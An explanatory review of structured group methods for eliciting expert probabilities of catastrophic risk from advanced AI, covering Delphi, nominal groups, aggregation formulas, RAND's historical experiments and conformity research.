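# Group methods for eliciting expert judgements of risk from advanced AI

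## Why experts are asked about AI risk, and in which formats

Expert elicitation is any planned procedure for obtaining judgements, often probabilities, from people who know a subject. Risk analysts rely on it when there is little data, for instance to estimate how often a rare fault in a nuclear plant would lead to an accident. Researchers and governments now use it to ask machine-learning researchers, security specialists and experienced forecasters how likely advanced AI systems are to escape human control, cause mass deaths or cause human extinction. Some organisers question each expert separately and average the answers. Others have the experts exchange views, in meetings or through anonymous questionnaires, hoping that seeing one another's reasons will improve their answers.

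A group method can be better at producing agreement, accurate estimates or a clear record of the experts' reasons, and each needs to be checked separately because success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, a panel can agree closely on a number that is badly wrong, while a regulator can learn more from the clearly written reasons of a panel that never agrees than from any number. For AI catastrophe, a check on accuracy is mostly unavailable.

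### Why nobody can look the number up

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Those past cases form a reference class, and the frequency of accidents among them is the base rate. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) say that analysts of advanced AI would like to have incident data, or tests of each step of a scenario under conditions close to real use. They find the data lacking and such tests intractable, so they turn to expert elicitation.

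With a good theory, researchers can sometimes estimate the risk of an event that has never been recorded. Nobody has observed an asteroid strike that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) contrasts this case with AI, where the unknowns concern technological progress and governance and no comparable physical model exists.

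Some analysts have tried to estimate a base rate. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) used classes of past events that resemble the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most human work) to derive starting probabilities for AI-caused human extinction by 2070, ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas Groff sees this as a case for concern that does not rest on speculation. But the highest probability is more than 1,600 times the lowest, so the estimate depends mostly on the choice of class, which is a matter of judgement.

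*Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) separates uncertainty that comes from chance, which remains even with full information, from uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge, and lists expert elicitation among the ways to reduce the latter. For AI risk, elicitation can gather knowledge that is spread among experts, but it produces no new observations and so cannot supply knowledge that nobody has. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) complained that few people understand both AI development and the field in which the harm would occur, and that experts are scarce and elicitation is expensive. A virologist and a machine-learning engineer may each have half the knowledge needed for an estimate, which is the best argument for letting them discuss it.

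### Why nobody can score the answer

In 2017 jzima, a user of the forecasting website Metaculus, posted the question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* By October 2025 about 1,800 forecasters had answered, and their combined probability was 1%. The site plans to settle the question on 2 January 2100. If humans are extinct by then, nobody will be able to record the answer or receive a prize or congratulations for having been right. *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about a forecasting contest on such risks, raises this lack of reward as a possible reason why forecasters might lean toward low probabilities.

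For ordinary events, a common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. One component of the score is calibration, or how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, a member of an AI risk panel who gives 10% to each of fifty short-run events, such as a serious security breach at a named AI company within the year, is well calibrated at that level if about five of them happen. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) lists resolution as the other component, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that occur than to those that do not. Neither calibration nor resolution can be measured from a single question about extinction.

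A good record on other questions is less useful than one might expect for judging a forecaster's estimates of unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports the true probabilities. G does too, but never goes below 1%, so it would report a one-in-a-million chance as one in a hundred. F is the better forecaster, but would need on the order of a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of beating G on the Brier score. Their example gives F and G different events, which adds noise. By the same arithmetic, if both answered the same questions, the number would fall to something like a hundred thousand, which is still more than any AI expert has answered.

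Researchers can partly test long-range forecasters by scoring their near-term predictions. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered domain experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate. This result gives no reason to prefer either group's estimates for 2100. *Conditional Trees*, by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, aimed to find early questions that bear more directly on the distant one. Interviews with 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters produced 75 questions whose answers would shift the participants' views on the risk of extinction from AI. *Artificial General Intelligence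 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, finds that the field still lacks resolved forecasts for testing calibration.

The other substitute is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* for questions whose outcomes won't be known soon. Organisers randomly assign accurate forecasters to separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer, which can be scored within days. If the rules prevent collusion and lazy guessing, the best way to predict another careful team's answer should be to work out the right answer oneself. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede that teams are still predicting opinion, and they treat the score as an imperfect proxy. Narayanan and Kapoor add that once a tournament has published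 its medians, later forecasters can simply aim for those.

People may also answer differently when their forecasts won't be scored. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They suggest that people look for confirming evidence more freely when the result is less likely to embarrass them. The pattern would also fit people who expect the danger to arrive late.

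Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that probability estimates of AI risk should not be used in public policy. Touzet and colleagues defend numerical estimates because these let analysts compare scenarios and state how unsure they are. However, they too warn against giving a figure extra weight because it looks precise. In either case, a reader who cannot check an estimate against an outcome has to ask how the experts arrived at it.

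### What a participant does and sees

In an individual survey, each expert answers a questionnaire once, alone, and without seeing anyone else's answers. The researchers then take the average or median of the answers as the judgement of a statistical group, meaning one whose members never interact.

In a focus group, a moderator brings a handful of people together, raises a subject such as what would convince them that a model is dangerous, and makes sure that everyone gets to speak. Participants respond to one another aloud. Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues (2024), in *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting consensus methods in medicine, note that researchers may keep holding sessions until no new insights come up. The purpose is usually to learn how people reason rather than to get a numerical estimate.

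An interacting group is an ordinary committee. Its members discuss a question openly, without a set procedure, and give one joint answer. They decide who speaks first and for how long.

In the nominal group technique, each member first writes an answer in silence. The members then present their answers in turn, discuss them, and answer again privately. The classic version collects ideas and ends in a vote or ranking, but a panel can use the same steps to estimate probabilities. Members know who said what. Logullo and colleagues recommend no more than nine members and a trained facilitator to limit unhealthy group dynamics. *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* (McMillan, King and Tully, 2016) lists prompt results among the technique's features.

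The Delphi format grew out of Cold War research at RAND and doesn't require the panel to meet. Each expert fills in a questionnaire, with reasons, and the organiser returns a summary that shows the group's average and how the expert's own answer compares. The expert may then revise their answer, and the cycle repeats. Panel members remain anonymous to each other throughout. *Job satisfaction criteria to improve general practitioner recruitment*, a medical Delphi study, gives the usual reason for anonymity, which is to avoid the effects of dominance, authority and affiliation. Because the experts don't have to meet, the panel can be large. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the format to ask 272 experts about 24 AI risks. Variants are common. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses one called the IDEA protocol, in which experts discuss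 their first estimates before revising them privately.

Participants in a deliberative workshop receive material, argue over it for a day or longer, and record their conclusions or disagreements. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* came out of such a workshop. It reports that participants had doubts about using language models in place of scarce human experts, since the method is unproven, but strongly wanted to test it, and an average could not have expressed both views.

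Each member of a forecasting team posts their own probability with a rationale (the written reason for an estimate), reads their teammates' posts, and updates as often as they like over weeks or months. The organisers combine the latest forecasts and score forecasts on questions whose outcomes become known.

| Format | Are first answers private? | Do members know who said what? | Do members exchange reasons? | Usual output |
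|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual survey | Yes | No | No | Number |
| Focus group | No | Yes | Yes, aloud | Account of the arguments |
| Interacting group | No | Yes | Yes, aloud | One joint number, ranking or decision |
| Nominal group technique | Yes | Yes | Yes, in turn and then in discussion | Ranking, sometimes a number |
| Delphi panel | Yes | No | Yes, in writing, through the organiser | Number or ranking |
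| Deliberative workshop | Usually not | Yes | Yes, at length | Account of the arguments |
| Forecasting team | Varies | Varies | Yes, mostly in writing | Number with rationales |

In practice, exercises mix these formats, so the label alone can mislead. Logullo and colleagues list an in-person meeting to finalise the recommendations as a common modification of Delphi. Panellists who meet this way are no longer anonymous to each other when they settle the result.

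### How other members change an expert's answer

Informational influence occurs when people change their answers because they treat others' answers or reasons as evidence. For example, a software engineer might put the chance of an AI-assisted attack blacking out a national grid within five years at 1%, then raise it to 4% after a grid operator on the same panel explains that many substations run equipment that nobody can patch. Normative influence occurs when people change their answers to avoid standing out or to gain acceptance. A safety researcher who privately puts the chance of loss of control at 30% might hear everyone else say less than 2% and report 5% to avoid looking like a crank.

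The two are hard for an observer to tell apart, because both move an expert's estimate towards the others. They can also occur together. The fact that several informed people say 2% is itself some evidence, so the safety researcher might have been right to come down part of the way. A written rationale helps because it may show whether the expert had a new reason for changing the estimate.

Dominance means that one member influences the group's answer more than their knowledge warrants. Suppose the panel is estimating the risk of election interference. The research director of a large AI company speaks first and says 20%, and the group settles near 20%, although the political scientist, who knows far more about elections, had written 3%. Anonymity would hide the director's title, but it would also hide the political scientist's, and so remove a fair reason to give the 3% estimate more weight.

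Convergence is a fall in the spread of answers between rounds, whether or not the answers become more accurate. If a panel's estimates of the probability of loss of control range from 0.5% to 40% in the first round and from 2% to 10% in the second, the panel has converged. Its calibration may have improved or worsened, because members may have pooled what they know, or those with the highest and lowest estimates may have tired of defending them.

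### Combining the answers is a choice

When experts never meet, someone still has to choose a formula for combining their estimates into a group answer. Suppose five experts give the probability of an AI catastrophe this century as 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 63.1 ÷ 5, or 12.6%. The median, the middle answer, is 2%. A third option is the geometric mean of odds, which uses a scale where going from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as going from 1% to 10%. The first step is to convert each probability *p* into odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and take the natural logarithm of the odds.

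| Probability | Odds | Logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00100 | −6.907 |
| 1% | 0.01010 | −4.595 |
| 2% | 0.02041 | −3.892 |
| 10% | 0.11111 | −2.197 |
| 50% | 1.00000 | 0.000 |

The logarithms add up to −17.591, and a fifth of that is −3.518. Undoing the logarithm gives odds of e^(−3.518) ≈ 0.0297. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 0.0297 ÷ 1.0297 ≈ 0.029, or 2.9%.

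A regulator who had decided to act above 5% would act on the mean of 12.6%, but not on the median or the geometric mean of odds. The mean is right if each of the five experts is equally likely to be the one who understands the problem, but the expert at 50% then supplies 10 of the 12.6 percentage points. The median ignores how extreme the outer answers are. The geometric mean of odds has the advantage that evidence which doubles every expert's odds also doubles the group's, but it is sensitive to very low answers. If the lowest expert had said 0.001% instead of 0.1%, it would fall from 2.9% to 1.2%, while the mean would hardly change.

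No formula for combining experts' judgements can make up for a lack of independence between them. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* attributes the advantage of crowds over single judges partly to diverse expertise and independent decisions. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* (Zellner, Abbas and colleagues, 2021) reports that shared information and education make forecasts hard to combine. If five experts have all read the same three papers, their answers provide less information than five independent opinions would, even if they answer separately.

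Suppose the five experts then discuss the question, and afterwards the one who said 50% says 10% while the others keep their estimates. The mean drops from 12.6% to 4.6% and the geometric mean of odds from 2.9% to 1.9%, but the median stays at 2%. Whether the discussion changed the group's answer therefore depends on the formula used to combine the estimates, and a fair comparison has to use the same formula before and after. Even then, the comparison doesn't show why the expert moved. When a group's answer differs from the average of its members' private answers, the difference may come from knowledge they shared or from pressure to agree.

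## The first Delphi study and the trials that compared it with meetings

In the early 1950s Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, wanted to know how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output to a stated level. Nobody had fought such a war, so they had no past cases to count and asked seven experts. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* lists them as four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer.

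The experts answered anonymously, and their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes the series of in-depth questionnaires that followed, with "controlled opinion feedback" in between, meaning that the organisers decided what each expert learned about the others' views. In the last round the estimates ranged from 167 to 360, which reduced the ratio of highest to lowest from 100 to about two.

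Dalkey and Helmer wanted the most reliable consensus they could get from the group. They came close to one, but couldn't check whether it was reliable because the war never happened. If the true number was 1,000, the experts' first answers spanned it but their final answers excluded it, and an Air Force planner who read only the final range would have been more confident and wrong. The panel's near-consensus also didn't persuade everyone outside it. According to heise online, the Air Force, which flew the long-range bombers, welcomed the report, but the Navy rejected it.

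### Testing Delphi on questions with known answers

In 1968 Dalkey began a series of experiments that could show whether the method made answers more accurate. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports that RAND paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate numbers from almanacs, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965 or how many women marines were serving at the end of the Second World War. The students didn't know these numbers but knew enough related facts to make an informed guess, and Dalkey could check every guess. Between rounds the students saw the median of the group's answers and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarters. Dalkey took the median of the last round as the group's answer.

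Students' answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. Dalkey therefore measured error by ratio, as the absolute value of ln(*estimate* ÷ *true answer*). A perfect estimate has an error of 0, and an estimate of either twice or half the true answer has an error of 0.69.

In the most direct comparison with meetings, ten graduate students who were working at RAND for the summer formed two groups of five. Each group answered ten questions in face-to-face discussion and ten by anonymous questionnaire from separate cubicles, with about two and a half hours for every five questions. The questionnaire groups were more accurate on 13 of the 20 questions and the meetings on 7. Someone tossing a fair coin 20 times would get 13 or more heads about 13% of the time, so the result alone is weak evidence, and Dalkey says that it was not statistically significant. (A separate analysis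 of ranks did favour the questionnaires.)

The meetings in this trial were also better run than most committees. A randomly chosen leader had the group list everything relevant that its members knew, devise several ways of working out an answer, try each of them and judge which was soundest before looking for a consensus. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how Delphi compares with unstructured meetings, the kind most people have in mind when they complain about meetings.

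Another experiment used the two formats in sequence. Twenty-three people answered 20 questions alone, saw the median and quartiles, and answered again. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and answered a third time. The table shows how many questions the group's answer got better or worse on, in this experiment and in Dalkey's other main comparisons.

| What changed | More accurate | Same | Less accurate |
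|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires with feedback instead of a meeting | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| 23 people see the median and quartiles | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| The same 23 people then discuss in small groups | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| All eleven groups that received feedback | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| People reconsider after 24 hours, without feedback | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| People reconsider after half an hour, without feedback | 4 | 9 | 7 |

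Dalkey concludes that discussion has no advantage over taking the median of separate answers, which fits these figures well. He also makes the stronger claim that discussion more often than not makes a group's estimate worse. The evidence for this is weaker, because discussion improved nine answers and worsened eight in the small-group experiment.

Dalkey relies partly on a dissertation by Campbell, who had groups of graduate students forecast 16 economic indices. Some groups used Delphi and the others used any method they liked. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 indices and the other groups on 2. Campbell then brought all the groups together to discuss a few of the indices in person. After the discussion, the Delphi groups' answers got worse in seven cases out of nine, while the other groups' answers improved in six out of nine. One explanation is that the Delphi groups' answers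 had less room to improve. In Dalkey's own data, when a group's first answer was already very accurate, changing it tended to make it worse.

The evidence for feedback itself is firmer. Across the eleven groups, the median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions and further away on 51, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. No group got worse on more questions than it improved on. The first-round median is the answer of a statistical group, so Delphi also outperformed that format. But the gain was small. Dalkey himself calls it "not particularly impressive", and the median's accuracy didn't change on 80 of the 220 questions.

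### Where the improvement came from

People might improve on a second try because they have thought for longer. To test this, Dalkey had two groups answer again without feedback, and neither improved (see the last two rows of the table). He adds that both groups showed definite improvement after receiving feedback in a third round, but his figures support this for only one of them, whose answers became more accurate on nine questions and less accurate on five. In the other group, six answers got better and six got worse.

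Dalkey explained the benefit of feedback by looking at who changed their answers. The people who kept their first estimate tended to be near the median and more accurate than those who changed. When the others moved towards the median, the average moved towards the more accurate estimates.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the true number of telephones is 1,000 and five students answer 100, 200, 800, 1,000 and 1,200. Because the answers differ by such large factors, we average them with the geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, which is about 454. The students then learn that the median is 800. The two with the lowest answers raise them to 400, and the other three keep theirs. The geometric mean rises to about 688, much nearer the truth, although nobody has told the two students anything about telephones. The median is still 800. It can only change if somebody's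 new answer crosses it or somebody at the median moves, so convergence on the median alone can't improve it.

Movement towards the median cannot by itself explain why the medians in Dalkey's experiments improved. Among people equally far from the median, those whose answers were further from the truth changed them more, as if they had some sense of being wrong. Dalkey compares the two effects to forces and finds the pull of the median much stronger than the pull of the true answer.

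This imbalance is a problem for anyone who reads agreement as a sign of accuracy. Agreement was some guide to accuracy in the first round, when questions with a wide spread of answers had larger errors on average. After feedback, the spread shrank by more than the error did. So a group that had converged to a given spread was further from the truth than one that had started with it, and Dalkey concludes that there was "too much convergence". By the same reasoning, the bomb study's narrow final range of 167 to 360 deserved less trust than the same range would have in the first round.

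Reading each other's reasons did not make the students more accurate. In the experiment that tested this, people whose second answer lay outside the middle half of the first-round answers had to explain it, and the organisers gave the group a summary of the explanations before the third round. A control group saw only numbers. Dalkey points out, though, that the reasons were only further opinions from people who had no new information. A follow-up experiment supports this reading. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, added a relevant fact to the median and quartiles, and accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount. More people also changed their answers. For an AI risk panel, the two results suggest that exchanging rationales is most useful when they contain something the other members don't know, such as the results of an unpublished test of a model.

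Dalkey also looked for a way to tell good group answers from bad ones when nobody knows the truth. He had students rate their confidence or competence on each question, usually from 1 to 5. The students who rated themselves highest were no more accurate than the whole group, but the group's average rating for a question was a better guide to accuracy. The group's answer was off by a factor of about 1.15 where the average rating was 3 or more and the answers were close together, and by a factor of 3 or more where the average rating was below 2. Dalkey hoped that organisers could use the average rating and the spread of answers to attach an accuracy score to any Delphi result.

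A panel on AI risk could easily collect such ratings, but Dalkey could link ratings to errors only because he had the true answers to a few hundred similar questions, and nobody has such answers for AI catastrophe. His students' confidence also partly reflected how familiar they were with a topic, and no panellist is familiar with human extinction.

### Critics, reviews and a count of the studies

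Dalkey guessed that by 1969 organisations had completed or planned well over a hundred Delphi studies. Five years later RAND published *Delphi Assessment*, an attack on the method by one of its own researchers. Sackman (1974) judged Delphi by the standards that social scientists apply to questionnaires and experiments, and called it unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He allowed that it might be useful as an informal way of generating ideas, but he wanted rigorous questionnaire techniques to replace it for anything more.

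The book-length version, *Delphi Critique* (1975), argues that organisers had no systematic way of defining or choosing experts, so another team could not repeat the selection. It also says they presented a collection of raw opinions as a systematic prediction. Sackman argued that the final agreement was a product of "manipulated group suggestion" and not a real consensus. The pull of the median that Dalkey measured fits this last charge. But Sackman was testing Delphi against a standard of good research practice and did not systematically compare it with rival techniques. A committee would fail that standard too, and a method that fails it can still give better answers than a committee.

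Sackman also claimed that expert and lay opinions were indistinguishable in most cases. If so, we can learn a good deal about expert panels from experiments on students, but an organiser would have little reason to recruit experts.

Woudenberg's 1991 review of the experimental literature, *An evaluation of Delphi*, was similarly negative. It found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgements. Woudenberg attributed the consensus in Delphi studies mainly to the pressure to conform that panellists feel when they see the group's median, and found no support for the view that it comes from the spread of information. In the previous section's terms, the influence would be mostly normative. Anonymity doesn't rule this out, since a person can feel uncomfortable at being far from the median even if nobody else knows. Dalkey's figures don't show which kind of influence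 was at work, because either would have moved students towards the median. Experiments designed to separate conformity from learning are better evidence.

Rowe and Wright's 1999 review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, counted the results of the studies that had measured how well Delphi performed.

| Delphi compared with | Delphi more accurate | Tie | Delphi less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
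| Statistical groups | 12 studies | 2 studies | 2 studies |
| Interacting groups | 5 studies | 2 studies | 1 study |

They found no consistent evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other structured procedures, such as the nominal group technique. Delphi's advantage over committees could therefore come from having a structure of any kind.

This count gives a narrow win the same weight as a large one, and a study of a few dozen students the same weight as a better one. Only eight of the comparisons were with interacting groups. Rowe and Wright also warn that the typical laboratory Delphi differs so much from the original procedure that its results are hard to generalise to Delphi as a whole. In many experiments, including most of Dalkey's, participants saw summary statistics but no reasons, and had no special knowledge to exchange. Such experiments may understate what a panel of real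 experts could gain. Even so, Delphi's 12 wins and 2 losses against statistical groups are hard to reconcile with Woudenberg's view that it adds nothing. The simplest interpretation is that feedback usually helps a little.

### Four formats on the same ten questions

The reviews compare results from experiments that used different people and different tasks. Graefe and Armstrong (2011), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets on an estimation task*, gave the same task to groups in four different formats. In a prediction market, participants trade contracts whose payoff depends on the right answer, and the market price serves as the group's estimate. Someone who thinks the price is too low can profit by buying, which pushes the price up.

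Graefe and Armstrong recruited 227 participants and formed 11 groups of about five people for each format. Each group gave percentage answers to ten factual questions. Overall, the differences in accuracy between the four formats were not statistically significant. On individual questions, Delphi did as well as the face-to-face meetings on eight and better on two. The prediction markets did worse than the meetings on three questions and better on none.

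The researchers also compared the groups' answers with the estimates participants had given alone beforehand. Delphi was more accurate than the simple average of these estimates, while nominal groups and markets improved on it little. The Delphi result agrees with most of the studies Rowe and Wright counted, and it means that someone who has already surveyed a group can expect a modest benefit from a further Delphi round.

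In an article recommending Delphi and prediction markets, Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007) called traditional meetings "an inefficient and ineffective method for making forecasts and decisions". But in this experiment, reported four years later, two of the three found no significant overall difference between meetings and either alternative. With only 11 groups per format, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage, but it makes a large one unlikely on this kind of task.

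Participants had clearer preferences than the differences in accuracy would justify. Graefe and Armstrong report that participants rated communication in person more favourably than communication by computer, and found meetings and nominal groups highly cooperative and effective. Those in prediction markets were the least satisfied and found their method the most difficult. Dalkey, however, thought from his own and other practitioners' experience that group members accepted a Delphi result more readily than a consensus reached by direct discussion. Both claims could be true, since people may enjoy a meeting and still resent its conclusion, but Dalkey was relying on recollection, while Graefe and Armstrong collected ratings. Busy AI researchers can decline an invitation or drop out between rounds, so an organiser may reasonably give some weight to which format they will tolerate.

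### From almanac questions to AI risk

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people answering factual questions in a laboratory, and estimating AI risk differs from that task in ways that could favour either format. The most important difference is how knowledge is spread among the members. Graefe and Armstrong chose a task in which no member held a piece of the answer that the others lacked, so discussion could add little except a second look at the same facts. On a panel of virologists and machine-learning engineers, members know things that others don't. Meetings, or any other format that lets members pass on facts, might do better there than meetings did on Graefe and Armstrong's questions. Graefe's thesis, *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, found markets particularly valuable where several members had valid information.

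The laboratory tasks also allowed very little time. Dalkey varied how long his students had for each question and found that their errors were smallest at about 30 seconds and somewhat larger at one or two minutes. He warned against applying this result to complicated forecasts or to situations where people can take in new information. Estimating the chance that an AI system escapes its developers' control means working through a chain of technical and institutional steps, and an expert may want days to read about them. Experiments with half-minute answers can't show whether that extra time would improve the estimate, or whether a group would use it better by talking or by writing.

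In Dalkey's data, the error of the median kept falling as groups grew, up to the largest size he used, 29 people. Comparing small groups of equal size therefore leaves out one of Delphi's practical advantages, which is that it can accommodate large panels. But adding members doesn't remove mistakes that they all share. Dalkey found that his groups' errors were larger than they would have been if the students' answers had simply scattered around the truth, because the students shared some mistakes. AI researchers who work for the same handful of companies probably share many too.

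There is some evidence that the results hold for questions other than almanac ones. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, gave 40 questions about the near future to eight groups of about 20 students and graduates. They could check the answers to 32 and found Delphi at least as effective as it had been on almanac questions. The spread of answers and self-rated confidence were even better guides to accuracy than before. This is encouraging for panels that predict next year's AI incidents. Graefe's thesis reports a field experiment in which Delphi and prediction markets performed equally well on long-term forecasting problems, but we can't infer from this whether either would beat a meeting or a plain survey.

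The chance of human extinction from AI is harder to judge than any of these. Dalkey divided the material given to decision-makers into knowledge, which has a great deal of evidence behind it; opinion, which has some; and speculation, which has little or none. His experiments dealt with opinion. He thought some of his results might also apply to speculation, but found it hard to say how useful "refined speculation" would be.

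On his account, feedback works only if the people who stand firm are, on average, closer to the truth than those who give way. This was true of the students guessing about telephones, presumably because those who knew something about the subject were more willing to trust their first answer. Experts judging the risk of extinction from AI may stand firm because they know more, or because they have defended a position in public for years. If the firmest members are no more accurate than the rest, feedback will still narrow the spread, but the median could move towards the truth or away from it. An organiser can partly protect readers by publishing the first-round median and spread next to the final ones, to show how much of the agreement existed before anyone saw the others' answers.

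## Experiments on conformity, feedback and dominant members

Suppose that the true value of some quantity is 40 and that three people estimate it at 10, 20 and 60. Their mean is 30, so the squared error of the mean is (30 − 40)², or 100. The squared errors of the three people are 900, 400 and 400, an average of 566.7. The variance of the estimates, meaning their average squared distance from their own mean, is (400 + 100 + 900) ÷ 3, or 466.7, and 566.7 − 466.7 = 100. The same relation holds for any set of estimates:

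squared error of the mean = average squared error of the individuals − variance of the estimates

A group's mean can be accurate because its members are accurate, or because their errors go in different directions and cancel out. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) call this the diversity prediction theorem in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*.

Suppose the three people now see one another's answers and revise their own. They might all move halfway towards the mean, or one might keep their answer while the other two move halfway towards it.

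| What the three people do | New estimates | Mean | Squared error of the mean | Average squared individual error | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their answers | 10, 20, 60 | 30 | 100 | 566.7 | 466.7 |
| Move halfway to the mean | 20, 25, 45 | 30 | 100 | 216.7 | 116.7 |
| Move halfway to the person who said 10 | 10, 15, 35 | 20 | 400 | 516.7 | 116.7 |
| Move halfway to the person who said 60 | 35, 40, 60 | 45 | 25 | 141.7 | 116.7 |

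Every kind of movement reduces the variance to 116.7, so an organiser who looks only at the spread can't tell whether the group has improved. Moving towards the mean makes each person more accurate but leaves the group's answer at 30. Moving towards the person who said 10 makes the group's answer worse, even though the average individual error falls because the person who started at 60 gets much closer to the truth. Moving towards the person who said 60 helps unless the other two go more than two thirds of the way, in which case the mean passes 50 and is further from the truth than it was at the start.

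### Conformity when the right answer is plain to see

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether people would repeat an answer that they could see was wrong. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) describes how he placed one participant among six to eight people who were secretly working for him, and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a reference line. On some trials Asch's helpers gave the same wrong answer, and the participant spoke after most of them. The 123 participants went along with the wrong answer on 36.8% of those trials. A later review of 44 close replications found an average of 25%.

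Asch's participants lost nothing by being wrong. Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern and paid about half of them one Swiss franc for each correct answer. The error rate was 33% without the payment and 25% with it. When the confederates answered correctly, almost nobody made a mistake, so poor eyesight can't explain the errors. A franc is a small reward, and Franzen and Mader leave open whether a larger one would remove the effect.

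Paying people for accuracy may not reduce conformity when the task is difficult. Franzen and Mader report a 1996 experiment by Baron and colleagues, who asked 90 people to identify figures they had briefly seen. Payment for accuracy cut conformity by about half when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. This makes sense if people follow others partly to be right. Someone who can't work out the answer has a good reason to copy people who seem sure of it, and a stronger reason when money is at stake. An expert judging the chance of an AI catastrophe is in the same position, since nobody can check the answer directly.

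To separate this informational influence from the wish to fit in, researchers let the participant hear the others and then answer in private. If participants erred only to avoid standing out, their errors should disappear. When Asch tried this, errors became much rarer but did not disappear. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* points out weaknesses in such comparisons. Researchers usually test different people in the public and private versions, and being told to write while everyone else speaks may itself change how a participant behaves.

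A group can also influence people whose answers are anonymous. In a 1955 study that Franzen and Mader summarise, Crutchfield asked people whether a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened. Only 19% of those who answered on their own agreed, compared with 58% of those who first saw a group agree, although the answers were anonymous. The samples were small (40 and 50 people), but the gap is large.

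These experiments support asking panellists for a private first estimate before they hear anyone else's. They give weaker support to anonymity, because it removes the embarrassment of disagreeing in front of colleagues but not the belief that so many people can't all be wrong.

### Seeing other people's numbers

Asch's confederates gave wrong answers on purpose, but the members of a real panel are trying to be right, so their answers contain information. Lorenz and colleagues tested how seeing one another's estimates affects a group's accuracy when everyone is honest. They put 144 students at ETH Zürich into groups of 12, seated them in separate cubicles, and asked six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had in 2006. Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds the students saw the group's mean, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing. The researchers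 paid for accuracy in every round, so nobody gained by agreeing with the others.

Seeing other people's estimates made participants' estimates much less diverse but did not significantly reduce the group's error. The groups behaved roughly like the three people in the table above who moved towards the mean.

The choice of average matters in this experiment because most students guessed too low and a few guessed far too high. The population density of Switzerland was 184 people per square kilometre, while the arithmetic mean of the first estimates was 2,644 and the geometric mean was 132. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean to judge the groups' accuracy. But the students who saw an average saw the arithmetic mean, which most of them could not have known was inflated, and they raised their low guesses towards it. Lorenz and colleagues attribute a slight fall in the groups'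 error partly to this skew, so the students may have improved more by luck than by learning.

They also found two side effects that would mislead an outside reader of the results. As the range of answers narrowed, the truth tended to fall near its edge or outside it. The students also became more confident, although the group as a whole was no more accurate. The narrow final range in Dalkey and Helmer's bomb study could mislead anyone who relied on it in the same way.

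Farrell (2011) analysed the same data in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* and objected that exchanging estimates had made individual students more accurate and earned them more money. In *Reply to Farrell*, Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) agree that individuals improved and use the error-and-diversity relation to explain why. If the group's error stays the same and the variance falls, the average individual error must fall by the same amount. They call the resulting danger "collective tunnel vision".

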